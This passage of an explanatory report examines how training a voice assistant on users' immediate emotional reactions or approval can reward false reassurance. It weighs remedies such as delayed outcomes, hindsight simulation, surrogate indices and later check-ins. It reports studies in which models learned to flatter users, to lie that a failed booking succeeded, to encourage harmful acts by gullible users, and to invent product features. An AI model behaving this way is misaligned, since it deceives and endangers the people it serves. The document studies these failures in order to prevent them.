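With the earlier invented numbers for the medicines example, the formula cuts the warning's probability from 0.80 to 0.57 when β is 1, to 0.31 when β is 2, and to 0.05 when β is 4. The reward is the same in all three cases, so a short pilot run could look acceptable and a longer one could be dangerous.

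Starting with a more reliable model delays the problem. If the original policy gives the warning 99 per cent of the time, training with β at 1 lowers that to 97 per cent, and β at 4 lowers it to 55 per cent. The same effect can occur without training, because some systems write several drafts and send the one with the highest predicted reward. If each draft has a 20 per cent chance of being the reassurance, and the reassurance always scores higher, a system that writes 16 drafts will send the reassurance 97 per cent of the time.

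In their experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that rewards often favoured agreement over correction, and that this gap caused behaviour to drift in every configuration they tried. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, traces sycophancy to the same weakness, a reward model that does not reliably distinguish help from agreement. OpenAI has also withdrawn product updates that made its models too flattering. *Position* (2026), a paper on designing language models for well-being, cites this as a sign that training for short-term approval can work against users' longer-term interests.

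### Learning which users to please

A model can also learn to treat some users worse than others. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained a model on approval and disapproval from simulated users. In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket and the booking software returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users disliked hearing about the error, so the model learned to say the booking had gone through, or to talk the user out of the trip.

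This experiment used ratings as feedback rather than emotions. But the lie would also make the traveller sound pleased, because they don't discover the truth until they are at the airport. Only a reward that uses later events could take that discovery into account.

In another setting, users told the model they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs or steal. Williams and colleagues made only 2 per cent of the users respond well to encouragement, and described those users as gullible or overdependent on the model. The model learned to encourage them and still gave the other 98 per cent appropriate advice, so a developer who looked at average behaviour would have seen almost nothing wrong. The result held when the researchers removed the word "gullible" and relied on other differences between users.

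Williams and colleagues designed the feedback to reward manipulation, and they accept that it doesn't represent users in general. Their argument holds even if only a small minority of real users would reward manipulation. A voice assistant might identify that minority more easily than a text model can, because a voice may reveal loneliness, age or confusion that the user never mentions. The experiment didn't test this, since it involved no speech.

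The obvious remedies worked poorly. Adding ordinary safety training data, even as three-quarters of the total, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, though it improved the model's scores on standard safety tests. Filtering out harmful conversations with a second model stopped the lies about bookings, but the trained model then learned to discourage people from booking at all, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. This is harder to detect than a lie because it could be sensible advice.

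A model can target people only if it can tell them apart. In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when it can't. They trained models on the simulated users from *RLVER*, about a quarter of whom privately want to hear that they did nothing wrong, and varied that share from zero to half. They then gave the models 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on who was at fault.

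Before training, the model sided with 34 per cent of the posters whom readers had judged to be at fault, without mentioning anything they had done wrong. Each increase of 10 percentage points in the share of approval-seeking users raised that figure by 3 to 4 points. When the training included no such users, the figure hardly changed. Whether rewarding users' emotions made the model side with these posters more often therefore depended on what pleased the users in the training.

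The models could still distinguish people who were at fault from people who weren't, but they sided with both groups more often, as if they had lowered the standard for everyone. Asking for honesty barely helped. The rate at which the models sided with posters at fault rose by 11 points when the posters asked to be told directly if they were wrong, and by 13 points when they made no such request. Beginning a call with "be straight with me about these tablets" may therefore do little to protect a user.

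When Zhang and colleagues let the model see each user's goal during training, the targeting that Williams and colleagues had found reappeared. The model sided with approval-seekers at least 96 per cent of the time, whether or not they were at fault, and became stricter with everyone else. A voice assistant probably falls somewhere between a model that sees users' goals and one that doesn't, since a caller's tone gives some clue to what they hope to hear.

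Replacing the emotion score with another model's rating of the whole conversation reduced the effect but didn't remove it. The rating model wasn't given the users' preferences, but it had access to their reactions, so its ratings probably reflected those preferences indirectly. A developer who replaces an affect reward with a general satisfaction score could have the same problem.

Zhang and colleagues recommend checking the mix of users and perhaps adding some who reward the model for challenging them. They also tried penalizing the model for taking the user's side, but the results varied between training runs. Their evidence comes from small models, simulated users and questions about who is to blame, and they don't claim to have a remedy ready for use. A developer who trains on real calls can't choose the callers this way, and would first have to find out how many hope to hear that they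 are right.

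## Using what happens later

A delayed outcome signal is evidence, collected after the conversation, of how things turned out for the user. It can track a user's reflective interest much better than tone of voice does. For example, if the developer waits to score the assistant until a traveller reaches the airport, the assistant is no longer rewarded for lying about the booking. But the signal arrives late and is often missing, and the developer has to work out which of the assistant's replies led to the outcome.

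### Building a reward from an outcome

The developer has to start by choosing an outcome. Three candidates for a voice assistant show how much depends on the choice.

| Outcome | Evidence of success | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Task completed | The college receives the late application by Friday | Tasks that the user would have been better off not doing |
| Question not repeated | The user doesn't ask about the same medicines again within a week | Users who gave up, asked someone else or believed a wrong answer |
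| Advice checked and found right | A pharmacist confirms what the assistant said | Poor delivery, and whether the user understood or followed the advice |

A reward for completed tasks would give the full reward to the assistant that sets a reminder for leftover antibiotics without comment. Counting repeated questions is a good way to detect misheard requests, but it would also favour the false reassurance about the two medicines, because a user who believes it has no reason to ask again. Only the pharmacist's check distinguishes the warning from the reassurance. Because it takes a professional's time, a developer can use it on a sample of calls at most, and most of that sample should be hard turns.

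Once the outcome is known, the developer has to decide which reply produced it, a problem that researchers call credit assignment. Suppose the user submits the late college application on Thursday. In the earlier call, the assistant broke the news about the missed deadline, then helped with the form, then set a reminder. A crude rule gives most of the credit to the last reply. A better one uses a model, trained on past calls with known outcomes, that predicts success from the conversation so far. Each reply then earns the change in the prediction:

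credit = P(success after the reply) − P(success before the reply)

Suppose the chance that the user applies in time is 10 per cent at the start, 60 per cent after the news, 80 per cent after the help and 90 per cent after the reminder. The three replies get rewards of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, so the largest reward goes to the news, which made the user groan.

The prediction can reflect correlation rather than cause. For example, users who accept help with the form may be determined enough that they would have applied anyway. If two replies are both acceptable, the assistant can choose between them at random, and the difference in outcomes then shows the effect of the choice. A developer can't randomize between a warning and a false reassurance, because the false reassurance would hurt some users.

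The developer should also set the waiting period before looking at any results. Friday is the natural limit for the application, and a day or two might be enough for the medicines. By then the developer may have retrained the assistant, so the log should record the reply's probability when it was given. The developer can then multiply the reward by the reply's current probability divided by its old one. A warning that had a probability of 0.80 during the call and has 0.60 now gets a weight of 0.75, because the old policy gave it more often than the current one would.

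### When there is no outcome

Most calls will have no known outcome. Counting these calls as successes rewards the assistant even when users have given up on it, while counting them as failures denies it credit for advice that worked. Leaving them out also skews the results when people with problems are more likely to call back. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers cause trouble, and the developer hears from 60 per cent of the users in trouble but only 10 per cent of the rest. Then 60 of the 150 known outcomes are bad, which suggests a failure rate of 40 per cent when the true rate is 10 per cent.

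Dividing each count by the chance of hearing back corrects this, since 60/0.6 is 100 and 90/0.1 is 900. But to learn those chances, the developer has to contact a random sample of the silent users and get answers from nearly all of them. Even a perfect survey is incomplete on hard turns, because users who heed a warning cannot report the harm they avoided.

Users can also live with the results of bad advice without ever recognising that the advice was bad. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed more than 500,000 text exchanges with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Conversations with a moderate or severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, values or actions had an above-average approval rate. The rate fell below average when users appeared to have acted on the chatbot's words against their own values, for example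 by sending a message it had drafted for an ex-partner. But it stayed above average when users had adopted a false belief, apparently because they hadn't noticed it was false.

The ratings are low partly because Sharma and colleagues used expressions of regret to help identify those cases. Anthropic also cautions that people tend to rate conversations that stand out, so the sample probably contains too many extremes. The finding about false beliefs matters more for a developer, because waiting for the user's own verdict corrects only the mistakes that the user discovers. Asking users to judge again has the same limit, so someone has to check the facts to catch the other mistakes.

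### Simulated hindsight

A developer can avoid both the wait and the harm by simulating what would have happened. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) call their version Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation. The evaluator, a person or another model, rates the advice after seeing a plausible outcome. A hindsight rating is one made with knowledge of a real or simulated outcome.

The method rests on a distinction between two ways of valuing advice. Someone who rates advice on the spot is rating a future they imagine. Liang and colleagues call this the foresight value: the benefit the user expects, given what they believe after the conversation. The hindsight value is the benefit to expect given the likely facts, according to a separate model of the world. With *s* for the facts and *U(s)* for how well things go for the user if those are the facts,

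foresight value = E[U(s)], with *s* drawn from the user's beliefs

hindsight value = E[U(s)], with *s* drawn from the world model

An assistant can raise the foresight value by giving better advice or, often more easily, by making the user more optimistic. That optimism does not change what happens later, such as whether two medicines interact.

Suppose relief from the headache is worth +1 and a dangerous reaction −10. After the reassurance, the user thinks the risk is 2 per cent and takes both medicines, so the foresight value is 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × (−10) = 0.78. If a world model estimates the risk at 95 per cent, the hindsight value is 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × (−10) = −9.45. After the warning, the user takes neither medicine and scores 0 on both measures. Training on foresight favours the reassurance by 0.78, while training on hindsight favours the warning by 9.45. An affect reward is closer to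 foresight, because users sound pleased when they expect a good outcome.

Liang and colleagues tested the idea on a text chatbot that advises shoppers. The shopper sees three products but not their features, and has one firm requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. The chatbot can see a table of the features. During training, a large language model plays the shopper. It talks to the chatbots of two stores and decides what to buy, if anything. In ordinary training, it then judges which store served it better. In hindsight training, it finds out whether the product meets the requirement before judging. The chatbot learns from 10,000 of these comparisons.

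Liang and colleagues defined a true utility to measure what the shopper really gained. It is 0 if the shopper buys nothing and −1 if the product lacks the required feature. Otherwise it is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so someone who pays $1,860 when the cheapest suitable television cost $1,438 scores 0.77.

With simulated shoppers, ordinary training pushed satisfaction to 0.97 on a scale from −1 to +1, while true utility fell to −0.71. The chatbot had learned to say that products had features they lacked. With hindsight training, satisfaction was only 0.41, but true utility was +0.18.

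They then recruited 200 people, and each went through one of ten shopping scenarios with a chatbot trained in one of the two ways. Participants asked about features and prices, made a decision and rated the service from 1 to 5. Those who had bought something then learned whether it met the requirement. Everyone gave a second rating. Buyers also chose whether to keep or return the product, and this choice measured regret.

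| Measure | Ordinary training | Hindsight training |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Hindsight rating | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The immediate ratings hardly differ, although one chatbot was misleading people and the other was mostly serving them well. A reward computed from participants' voices at that moment would probably have missed the difference too, though the study recorded no speech. Immediate ratings were also more informative when the chatbot was more honest. They correlated with true utility after hindsight training but showed no significant correlation after ordinary training.

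Shopping for a television is a narrow test. Each shopper had one requirement, the right answer was in a table, the purchases were imaginary and the outcome came within minutes. The worst news a shopper could hear was that no product was suitable. Some evidence suggests that the benefit extends beyond shopping. On a set of hallucination tests, a model trained only on shopping averaged 0.50 after hindsight training, compared with 0.44 before either kind of training and 0.43 after ordinary training. But those tests measure accuracy, so they don't show how the model would treat a frightened caller.

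### What the simulation has to get right

The world model must not treat the assistant's claims as facts. If its input includes the assistant's claim that "most people have no problem with that", it may simulate a pleasant evening even if the claim is false. Liang and colleagues suggest leaving the conversation out of the world model's instructions. The assistant's words should affect the outcome only through what the user decides to do.

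The world model can be fairly inaccurate and still help. When Liang and colleagues replaced the large world model with the small model they were training, true utility fell from 0.18 to 0.12. They argue, correctly, that the assistant has no incentive to distort the world model's errors, because nothing it says can affect them. But the assistant can still learn those errors. In the medicines example, training favours the warning as long as the world model's estimate of the risk is above about 9 per cent. If the estimate were wrongly set at 5 per cent, training would favour the reassurance every time. For medicines, a developer would do better to take the risk from a database of interactions than from a language model's general knowledge.

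Simulated users also have to make the decisions real users would. Liang and colleagues compared their simulated shopper with 30 people in each of ten scenarios. It preferred the same store as the majority in all ten, and its actions matched people's 95 per cent of the time. That is encouraging for shopping, but a caller in pain may take "probably fine" as permission more readily than a simulated user does.

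The simulation also has to run far enough into the future. One that ended an hour after the user took both tablets might show only that the headache had gone. Liang and colleagues prove that feedback approaches the ideal as the simulated period grows, provided that later events count for less. How long the period needs to be depends heavily on the rate of discounting. If each day counts 10 per cent less than the day before, the days after the first week still carry 48 per cent of the total weight, and those after the first month carry 4 per cent.

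The evaluator may also need to know about options the user never heard of. In one failure that Liang and colleagues report, a shopper needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks. The chatbot trained with hindsight recommended a suitable one for $950 and didn't mention another for $770. The shopper bought the more expensive machine. In training, this would have counted as a success, because the outcome shown covered only the chosen product. A voice assistant could similarly learn to warn the user correctly about the two medicines but never mention a safe painkiller, since a user who doesn't know about the painkiller won't miss it.

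### Predicting a late outcome from early signs

Developers who want real outcomes but can't wait for them can look for a surrogate, an early measure that predicts the late one. Cancer researchers use tumour size in this way to predict survival. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several early measures into a single prediction. They need two sets of data. The first comes from an experiment and records who got the treatment and the early measures. The second comes from past records and contains the early measures and the late outcome, but not the treatment. If *S* stands for the early measures, *X* for what was known about each person beforehand and *Y* for the late outcome, the surrogate index is

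index = E[Y | S, X]

The researcher estimates this formula from the past records and applies it to everyone in the experiment. The difference in the average index between the treated and untreated groups is the estimated long-term effect.

Athey and colleagues tried this on a job-training programme in California for which they already had nine years of results. They set aside the long-term results for one site, Riverside, and built the index from records at three other sites. An estimate based on the first six quarters of data came close to the programme's actual effect on employment over nine years. It was also more precise than the direct estimate, with a standard error 35 per cent smaller.

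The method needs a fair experiment, and past records in which the early measures predict the outcome just as they do in the experiment. It also assumes surrogacy, which is the assumption most likely to fail. Surrogacy means that once the early measures are known, knowing which treatment a person received does not help predict the outcome. The treatment can therefore affect the outcome only through the early measures. Athey and colleagues point out that a developer with only these two datasets cannot test this assumption, because neither dataset contains both the treatment and the outcome.

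Using the user's voice as the early measure can break the assumption badly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that in past calls things went well for 90 per cent of users who sounded pleased and 50 per cent of users who sounded annoyed. Half the users sounded pleased, so things went well for 70 per cent overall. A new policy then gives false reassurances in some of the calls that used to end in annoyance, and the share of pleased users rises to 80 per cent. The index predicts success for 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 50 = 82 per cent of users. But if things go well for only 20 per cent of the users who were falsely reassured, the real figure is

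0.5 × 90 + 0.3 × 20 + 0.2 × 50 = 61 per cent

The index predicts a 12-point improvement, but the policy causes a 9-point fall. A pleased voice, which used to follow a good answer, may now follow a comforting falsehood, so it no longer predicts the same outcome. Training makes this failure likely because it favours ways of pleasing people that were rare in the past records.

Hidden differences between users can bias the index even before the policy changes. People with a calm temperament may both sound content and look after their health, and an index fitted to their calls would attribute the benefits of their habits to the sound of their voices. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains that such a hidden cause leads to overestimates and can produce a surrogate paradox, in which short-term engagement rises while long-term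 retention falls. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) proposes a correction for the same problem.

Kallus and Mao (2020), in *On the role of surrogates in the efficient estimation of treatment effects*, say that strong surrogate conditions "almost always fail in practice". They instead treat the late outcome as missing data. The researcher measures it for some people and uses the early measures to make the estimate of the treatment's effect more precise. For a voice assistant, this means measuring the later outcome for a sample of users and using those results to decide how much to reward the assistant when a user sounds pleased.

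### Learning before the results arrive

Audio recommendation shows that early signs can work well when a developer has data on many completed outcomes. *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term* (2023) describes how Spotify once chose which podcasts to recommend by the chance that someone would listen immediately, then adopted longer-term goals. One goal was the number of days on which a person listened to a show in the 60 days after discovering it. This created a problem with new shows, which have no 60-day results.

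Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues (2025), in *Impatient Bandits*, solved it by learning from older shows how the first days of listening predict the rest. Their system starts with an estimate for each new show, updates it with each day's listening, and tracks the uncertainty in that estimate. In simulations built from real listening records, it did almost as well as a hypothetical system that had all 60 days of data at once. A system that judged shows only by whether people returned on the second day did poorly and, unlike one that waited for full results, never recovered.

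In a live test on Spotify, recommendations of recent shows led to over 50 per cent more listening days per recommendation than under the previous system, which waited 60 days. Across all shows the gain was 7 per cent, although slightly fewer recommendations led people to try something new. Without the knowledge from older shows, the system did about as badly in simulation as one that ignored early results.

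A voice assistant could update its estimates in the same way. After the warning about the medicines, the user might ask a minute later what else they could take, report the next morning that the headache had gone, and hear from a pharmacist within the week. Each of these signs would be better evidence than the "Oh, great" of what the user would endorse on reflection. The developer would still need many past calls with known final results to learn how much weight to give each sign, and some of those calls would have to include unwelcome news.

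Other companies' experience suggests that short-term results are usually a good guide to the long-term effects of ordinary changes. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. The experts largely agreed that a change with a good short-term effect seldom has a bad long-term one. The paper cites an analysis of 200 experiments at Netflix, in which the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95 per cent of the time. That analysis, *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023), nevertheless lists novelty, user fatigue and clickbait as reasons short-term and long-term effects can differ substantially.

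Reversals are more common when a company changes the quality of what it shows people, and these are the cases most like a hard turn. Facebook removed some of its quality controls, including those against clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active. A false reassurance is more like clickbait than like a new button, so a developer shouldn't expect the 95 per cent figure to apply to it.

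Sigerson and colleagues also describe how a good surrogate can stop working once a company optimizes for it. If people who are active after 7 days are usually still active after 60, a team might send a notification every 7 days. Activity on day 7 then rises but no longer predicts activity on day 60. The workshop concluded that nothing substitutes for a well-run long-term experiment, and that even a few such experiments are valuable for checking a surrogate.

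### Why return visits are a poor outcome

The long-term outcomes in this research are mostly measures of use, such as days active or minutes listened. People can return to a voice assistant because an answer failed, so return visits can be a misleading measure of success, though a convenient one because every log already contains them. Sigerson and colleagues report that when Microsoft deliberately gave some Bing users worse search results, those users at first put more effort into refining their searches and only gradually came back less often. A developer who counted activity in the first weeks would have mistaken the worse results for an improvement.

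People can also come back to something that does them no good. Psychologists distinguish liking, the pleasure an experience gives, from wanting, the drive to seek it again. The two usually go together, but people can want something they no longer enjoy, as when they keep checking a phone that has stopped entertaining them. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this happens with AI.

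Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five versions of a language model, Llama 3.1, and asked them to talk to it for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The versions ranged from cold and formal to strongly relationship-seeking, which meant joking, claiming feelings and experiences, and showing interest in the user. The researchers created them by directly adjusting the model's internal activity, which let them vary the strength of relationship-seeking in even steps and made it hard for participants to change the model's manner through conversation.

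In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session the advantage had shrunk to 4 points, because people found the relationship-seeking versions less engaging than at first and the relationship-avoiding ones more engaging. They rated neither kind as more helpful than the other.

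Attachment, however, grew. Each week, participants reported how sad they felt when the conversations ended. This sadness increased in every group, and faster with relationship-seeking versions, even as people felt less understood by the model. Those who had used these versions also ended the month more interested in seeking AI companionship. In 23 per cent of participants, wanting rose while liking fell. Kirk and colleagues estimate that for every 23 people who talk to a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one, one more person will show this pattern.

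After the four weeks, relationship-seeking had no discernible effect on emotional health (depression, anxiety and general well-being) or social health (loneliness and social connection). It did improve people's mood just after a conversation, by about 2.5 points on average, but that benefit faded over the month.

An affect reward would have detected the improvement in mood and favoured the relationship-seeking versions, most strongly at the start. A reward for return visits might have favoured them for longer, because it responds to wanting. This claim about return visits is an inference, since the study set the schedule and participants could not show wanting by choosing when to call. A month may also be too short for benefits or harms to health to appear. Still, a developer who waited four weeks and then counted visits could reward attachment without evidence that anyone was better off.

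Return visits are more useful if the developer records why users came back. A user who asks again about the same two medicines probably didn't get a clear answer. A user who comes back to say that the college accepted the late application has reported the outcome directly.

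## Asking users again after time to reflect

An email can show that the college accepted the late application, but not whether the user was glad that the assistant brought up the missed deadline. To find that out, a developer has to ask. In a reflective check-in, the developer asks the user to judge an earlier response again after they have had time to think and perhaps to learn how things turned out. The answer is the most direct evidence a developer can get of a user's reflective interest. This evidence can still be misleading, because users forget, many ignore the question, and some still believe the false answer they are judging.

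### Choosing the turns

People soon tire of follow-up questions, so a developer can ask about only a few turns per user. Suppose that 2 per cent of turns are hard turns. A random sample of 1,000 turns would contain about 20 of them, too few to show reliably how users judge warnings or refusals. If the developer draws half the sample from hard turns, the sample contains 500 of them. To estimate how users judge the assistant overall, the developer then gives each hard turn a weight of 0.02/0.5 = 0.04 and every other turn a weight of 0.98/0.5 = 1.96.

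Selecting hard turns by the user's question is safer than having software search the assistant's answers for warnings, corrections and refusals. That search would miss the false reassurance about the two medicines, which contains none of these. The developer can instead sample from all conversations about combining medicines, whatever the assistant answered and however the user sounded afterwards.

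### Choosing the moment

A check-in should come after the user has had a chance to learn the relevant facts but before they forget the conversation. For the college application, that means soon after Friday. For the medicines, a few days would give the user time to speak to a pharmacist.

Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, built a browser extension called BITE that tries to find the moment automatically. It works with written conversations in ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A language model sorts each conversation by topic, and if it fits one of nine (such as travel, shopping or homework), the extension asks the user to rate it straight away. When the user later opens an email on the same topic in Gmail, the extension measures how many words the two texts share. With *A* and *B* for the sets of different words in the conversation and the email, the similarity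 is

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

If *J* is above 0.5, the extension asks the user to rate the conversation again. For example, an email confirming a hotel booking could prompt a question about the travel advice that led to the booking.

That threshold is strict. If a conversation contains 300 different words and the email only 100, *J* cannot exceed 0.33, even if every word in the email also appears in the conversation. Gebreegziabher and colleagues acknowledge that counting shared words can miss related events and match unrelated ones. They also treat the email only as a sign that something relevant may have happened, not as proof that the user followed the advice.

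Many hard turns lead to no such email. The medicines question fits none of BITE's nine topics, and nobody sends a message to confirm that an evening passed without incident. A developer who uses events to trigger check-ins therefore also needs to ask everyone else on a fixed date, or the check-ins will cover only advice that led to something visible.

Right after an event can also be a bad time to ask. If the college rejects the application, the user may blame the assistant for suggesting it, just as people blame messengers for bad news. Waiting a day or two would give the disappointment some time to fade.

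### Asking by voice

A spoken question from a voice assistant also interrupts whatever the user is doing. *Mobile-Based Experience Sampling for Behaviour Research* (2015), a survey of methods for questioning people through their phones, warns that people who don't want to be interrupted put off answering and then have to rely on memory. It also reports that people's reaction to an interruption depends on how many they have had recently, which is a good reason to limit how often the assistant checks in with each user.

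In *Hello There! Is Now a Good Time to Talk?*, Cha, Kim and colleagues (2020) placed smart speakers in 20 shared university dormitory rooms for a week. The speakers asked the 40 residents whether it was a good time to talk, and collected 3,572 reports. The answers depended on how busy the residents were, what mood they were in and whether they were free to listen and speak. They also depended on whether the residents were arriving, leaving or changing activities, and on what their roommate was doing.

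Mood can affect who answers a later check-in, even though asking later is supposed to avoid the influence of mood. Cha and colleagues cite earlier research finding that people are easier to interrupt when they are in a good mood. If a check-in goes ahead only when the user agrees, people in a good mood will be over-represented among the answers.

Shared rooms also raise a privacy problem. A speaker that announces "Last week you asked about two medicines" may reveal a health problem to a roommate, who may even answer the question. The speaker should therefore say only that it has a question about an earlier request, and offer to send it to the user's phone. Many users might prefer that anyway. *Exploring Context-Aware Mental Health Self-Tracking* (Lim, Koh and colleagues, 2024) reports a four-week study of 20 people whose speakers accepted both touch and voice. Participants preferred answering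 by touch, and asking them as they moved from one activity to another could make them more likely to respond.

When voice is the only option, the question has to be short. *What Could Possibly Go Wrong When Interacting with Proactive Smart Speakers?* (2022) warns that interaction errors limit the everyday usefulness of speakers that start conversations. Users will make more mistakes if they have to remember seven spoken options than if they can answer "yes", "no" or "not sure". The speaker should repeat the answer so the user can correct it if the software misheard.

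### The reminder and the question

Someone who barely remembers a conversation will tend to report a general opinion of the assistant. BITE addresses this by showing the original question and answer and a summary of what the user has done since. A voice assistant has to give this reminder in a sentence or two, such as "Last Tuesday you asked whether you could take two medicines together, and the assistant told you not to." It could play the original recording instead, but that may revive the user's irritation as well as remind them of the facts.

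The developer should write the reminder from a fixed template. If the model in training writes the reminder, and its reward depends on the user's response, the model will learn to describe its past answers flatteringly.

What the answer measures depends on how the question is worded. A user asked "Are you happy with the answer you got?" may report their mood or how the evening went, while "Looking back, was that the right thing to tell you?" asks about the assistant's decision. Even small changes in wording can matter. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, recall a classic finding that people favour a medical treatment more when they hear its survival rate than when they hear the equivalent death rate, and conclude that asking people about their preferences also helps to form those preferences. A developer should try several wordings on random groups of users and distrust any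 result that depends on the wording.

It is also worth asking users whether anything was wrong with how the assistant spoke, and whether they have since found out if the advice was correct. The first question lets a user object to a brusque warning without rejecting the warning itself. The user who took neither medicine and lay awake with a headache may need separate questions to report that the advice was good despite the bad night.

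### From an answer to a training label

The answers can then become separate labels for what the assistant said and how it said it.

| Check-in answer | Use in training |
|---|---|
| The advice was right, and the user has checked it | Positive label for content |
| The advice was wrong, and the user has checked it | Negative label for content, once a reviewer confirms the error |
| The user has an opinion but hasn't checked | No label for content until someone checks the facts |
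| The assistant was rude, rushed or unclear | Negative label for delivery only |

The developer should base these labels on what users say in the check-in, because scoring their tone would again reward the assistant for how users sound.

Most turns will never get a label, so the developer needs a reward model to score the rest. To train it on comparisons, the check-in could describe the response the user received and another honest response, and ask which the user would now rather have had. If a share *p* of users choose response A over response B, the standard formula for the difference in their rewards is

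R_A − R_B = ln[ p / (1 − p) ]

If 80 per cent of users would have preferred a plain warning to one that opened with several sentences of sympathy, the plain warning's reward is higher by ln 4, or about 1.39. The developer gets a score for every turn, as with an affect reward, but this score is based on the judgments of people who had days to think.

### What the BITE trial found

Gebreegziabher and colleagues tested BITE with eight people for two weeks. The extension captured 182 conversations, and participants rated 71 of them both immediately and again later, an average of 44 hours apart. They rated several qualities of each conversation on a five-point scale, and the table shows how those ratings changed. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if nothing had really changed.

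| Quality | Ratings that changed | Rose | Fell | Average change | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 54 | 18 | 36 | −0.32 | above 0.1 |
| Trust | 40 | 8 | 32 | −0.38 | 0.045 |
| Clarity | 29 | 0 | 29 | −0.75 | 0.068 |
| Accuracy | 23 | 3 | 20 | −0.28 | above 0.1 |
| Harmfulness | 15 | 15 | 0 | +0.21 | 0.083 |

Users judged every quality worse on average the second time. Trust fell in 32 of the 40 cases where it changed, and it was the only quality whose change was statistically significant at the 0.05 level.

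That is weak evidence. With five qualities to test, there is about a 23 per cent chance that at least one would pass the threshold by luck, if the tests were independent. Clarity ratings fell 29 times and never rose, which would be very unlikely by chance if each rating were independent of the others, yet the p-value is 0.068. Probably a few participants account for most of the changes, in which case the trial is closer to having eight independent opinions than 71.

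The participants were also unusual. All were under 35 and used language models regularly, and five were students. Homework made up 69 per cent of the captured conversations, followed by shopping at 9.6 per cent. Homework help includes corrections but rarely involves a frightening diagnosis or a refusal on safety grounds. The trial therefore shows that software can collect delayed judgments, but not how people reconsider responses that are hard to hear.

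The interviews are more informative about why opinions change. One participant confidently repeated ChatGPT's account of a workplace policy to colleagues, until one of them explained that the policy had been repealed. A check-in before the colleague's correction would have recorded an endorsement of a false answer. Another participant raised two ratings after reading several papers on the subject of a school project. Both had learned something between their first and second judgments, which is what a check-in is supposed to capture.

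A voice assistant could also copy BITE's approach to consent. BITE stored browsing records on the user's own computer and asked at each follow-up whether the user would share those from between the conversation and the email. Most participants were comfortable with this, but three wanted finer control, such as approving individual web addresses.

### Who answers and what they remember

The trial is little evidence of how many ordinary users would reply, since participants earned up to $100, with bonuses for answering consistently. Suppose a developer asks 1,000 users about a warning, 200 reply, and 150 of those endorse it. That is 75 per cent of those who replied, but if nothing is known about the other 800, the endorsement rate among all 1,000 could be anywhere from 15 per cent (if none of the 800 endorse it) to 95 per cent (if all of them do).

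People who answer probably differ from those who don't. *Exploring Respondents’ Problems and Evaluation in a Survey Proposing Voice Inputs* found that people were more likely to answer by voice if they completely trusted that their responses would be confidential, or if they already used voice input in daily life. Voice check-ins may therefore over-represent people who like and trust the technology. Offering other ways to answer would help, as would following up with a random sample of users who didn't respond.

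Memory also distorts users' later ratings. People tend to remember an experience by its most intense moment and its end, and give little weight to how long it lasted. Users may remember a whole call as bad because it ended with a billing mistake, even if it included a correct warning. An assistant rewarded for remembered quality could learn to end every call with a cheerful compliment without improving its advice. Asking users about one specific response, and reminding them what it was, reduces both problems.

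Knowing the outcome can also make it seem like it was obvious all along. A user who learns that the college accepts almost every late application may decide that the assistant wasted time by explaining the deadline. Gebreegziabher and colleagues say they cannot separate this hindsight bias from better judgment or changed expectations.

Repeated check-ins may change users' attitudes as well. One BITE participant, who said the surveys drew attention to the model's habit of agreeing too readily, became more critical of its praise. That may be good for the user, but it gradually makes people who answer check-ins less like those who don't. BITE's immediate rating may also influence the later one if users try to be consistent. To measure these effects, a developer can skip the immediate rating for a random half of users and give another random group only one check-in, at the end.

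### When a misled user approves

The most serious weakness of asking users again is that those who still believe a false answer will probably endorse it. The Claude conversations studied by Sharma and colleagues fit this pattern. Users gave a thumbs-up less often than average when they had acted against their own values, but more often than average when they had adopted false beliefs.

Time alone may not be enough for users to recognize such mistakes. In a separate sample of 1.5 million conversations, Sharma and colleagues found users who accepted conspiracy theories the chatbot had validated, then ended relationships or sent confrontational messages. Most of these users still expressed belief in the theories and expressed no regret. The researchers could see only one conversation at a time, so some users may have changed their minds later without the researchers seeing it.

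A simple calculation shows how much depends on discovery. Suppose that 70 per cent of users who heard the true warning about the medicines endorse it at the check-in, since some never learn that it was right. Among users who heard the false reassurance, suppose that 95 per cent of those who still believe it endorse it, compared with 5 per cent of those who have discovered the truth. If *d* is the share who have discovered the truth, the reassurance's endorsement rate is

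0.95(1 − d) + 0.05d = 0.95 − 0.90d

This is higher than the warning's 70 per cent unless *d* is above about 28 per cent. If only one misled user in ten learns the truth, training on the check-ins would favour the reassurance, as training on the users' voices would.

The best remedy is to tell users the facts before asking for their judgment. The reminder could also say that a pharmacist reviewed the conversation and explain what the pharmacist concluded. The user's answer would then be closer to what they would endorse on reflection. Someone independent of the assistant has to supply the facts, and if the advice was dangerous, the developer must warn the user immediately instead of waiting for the survey to correct it.

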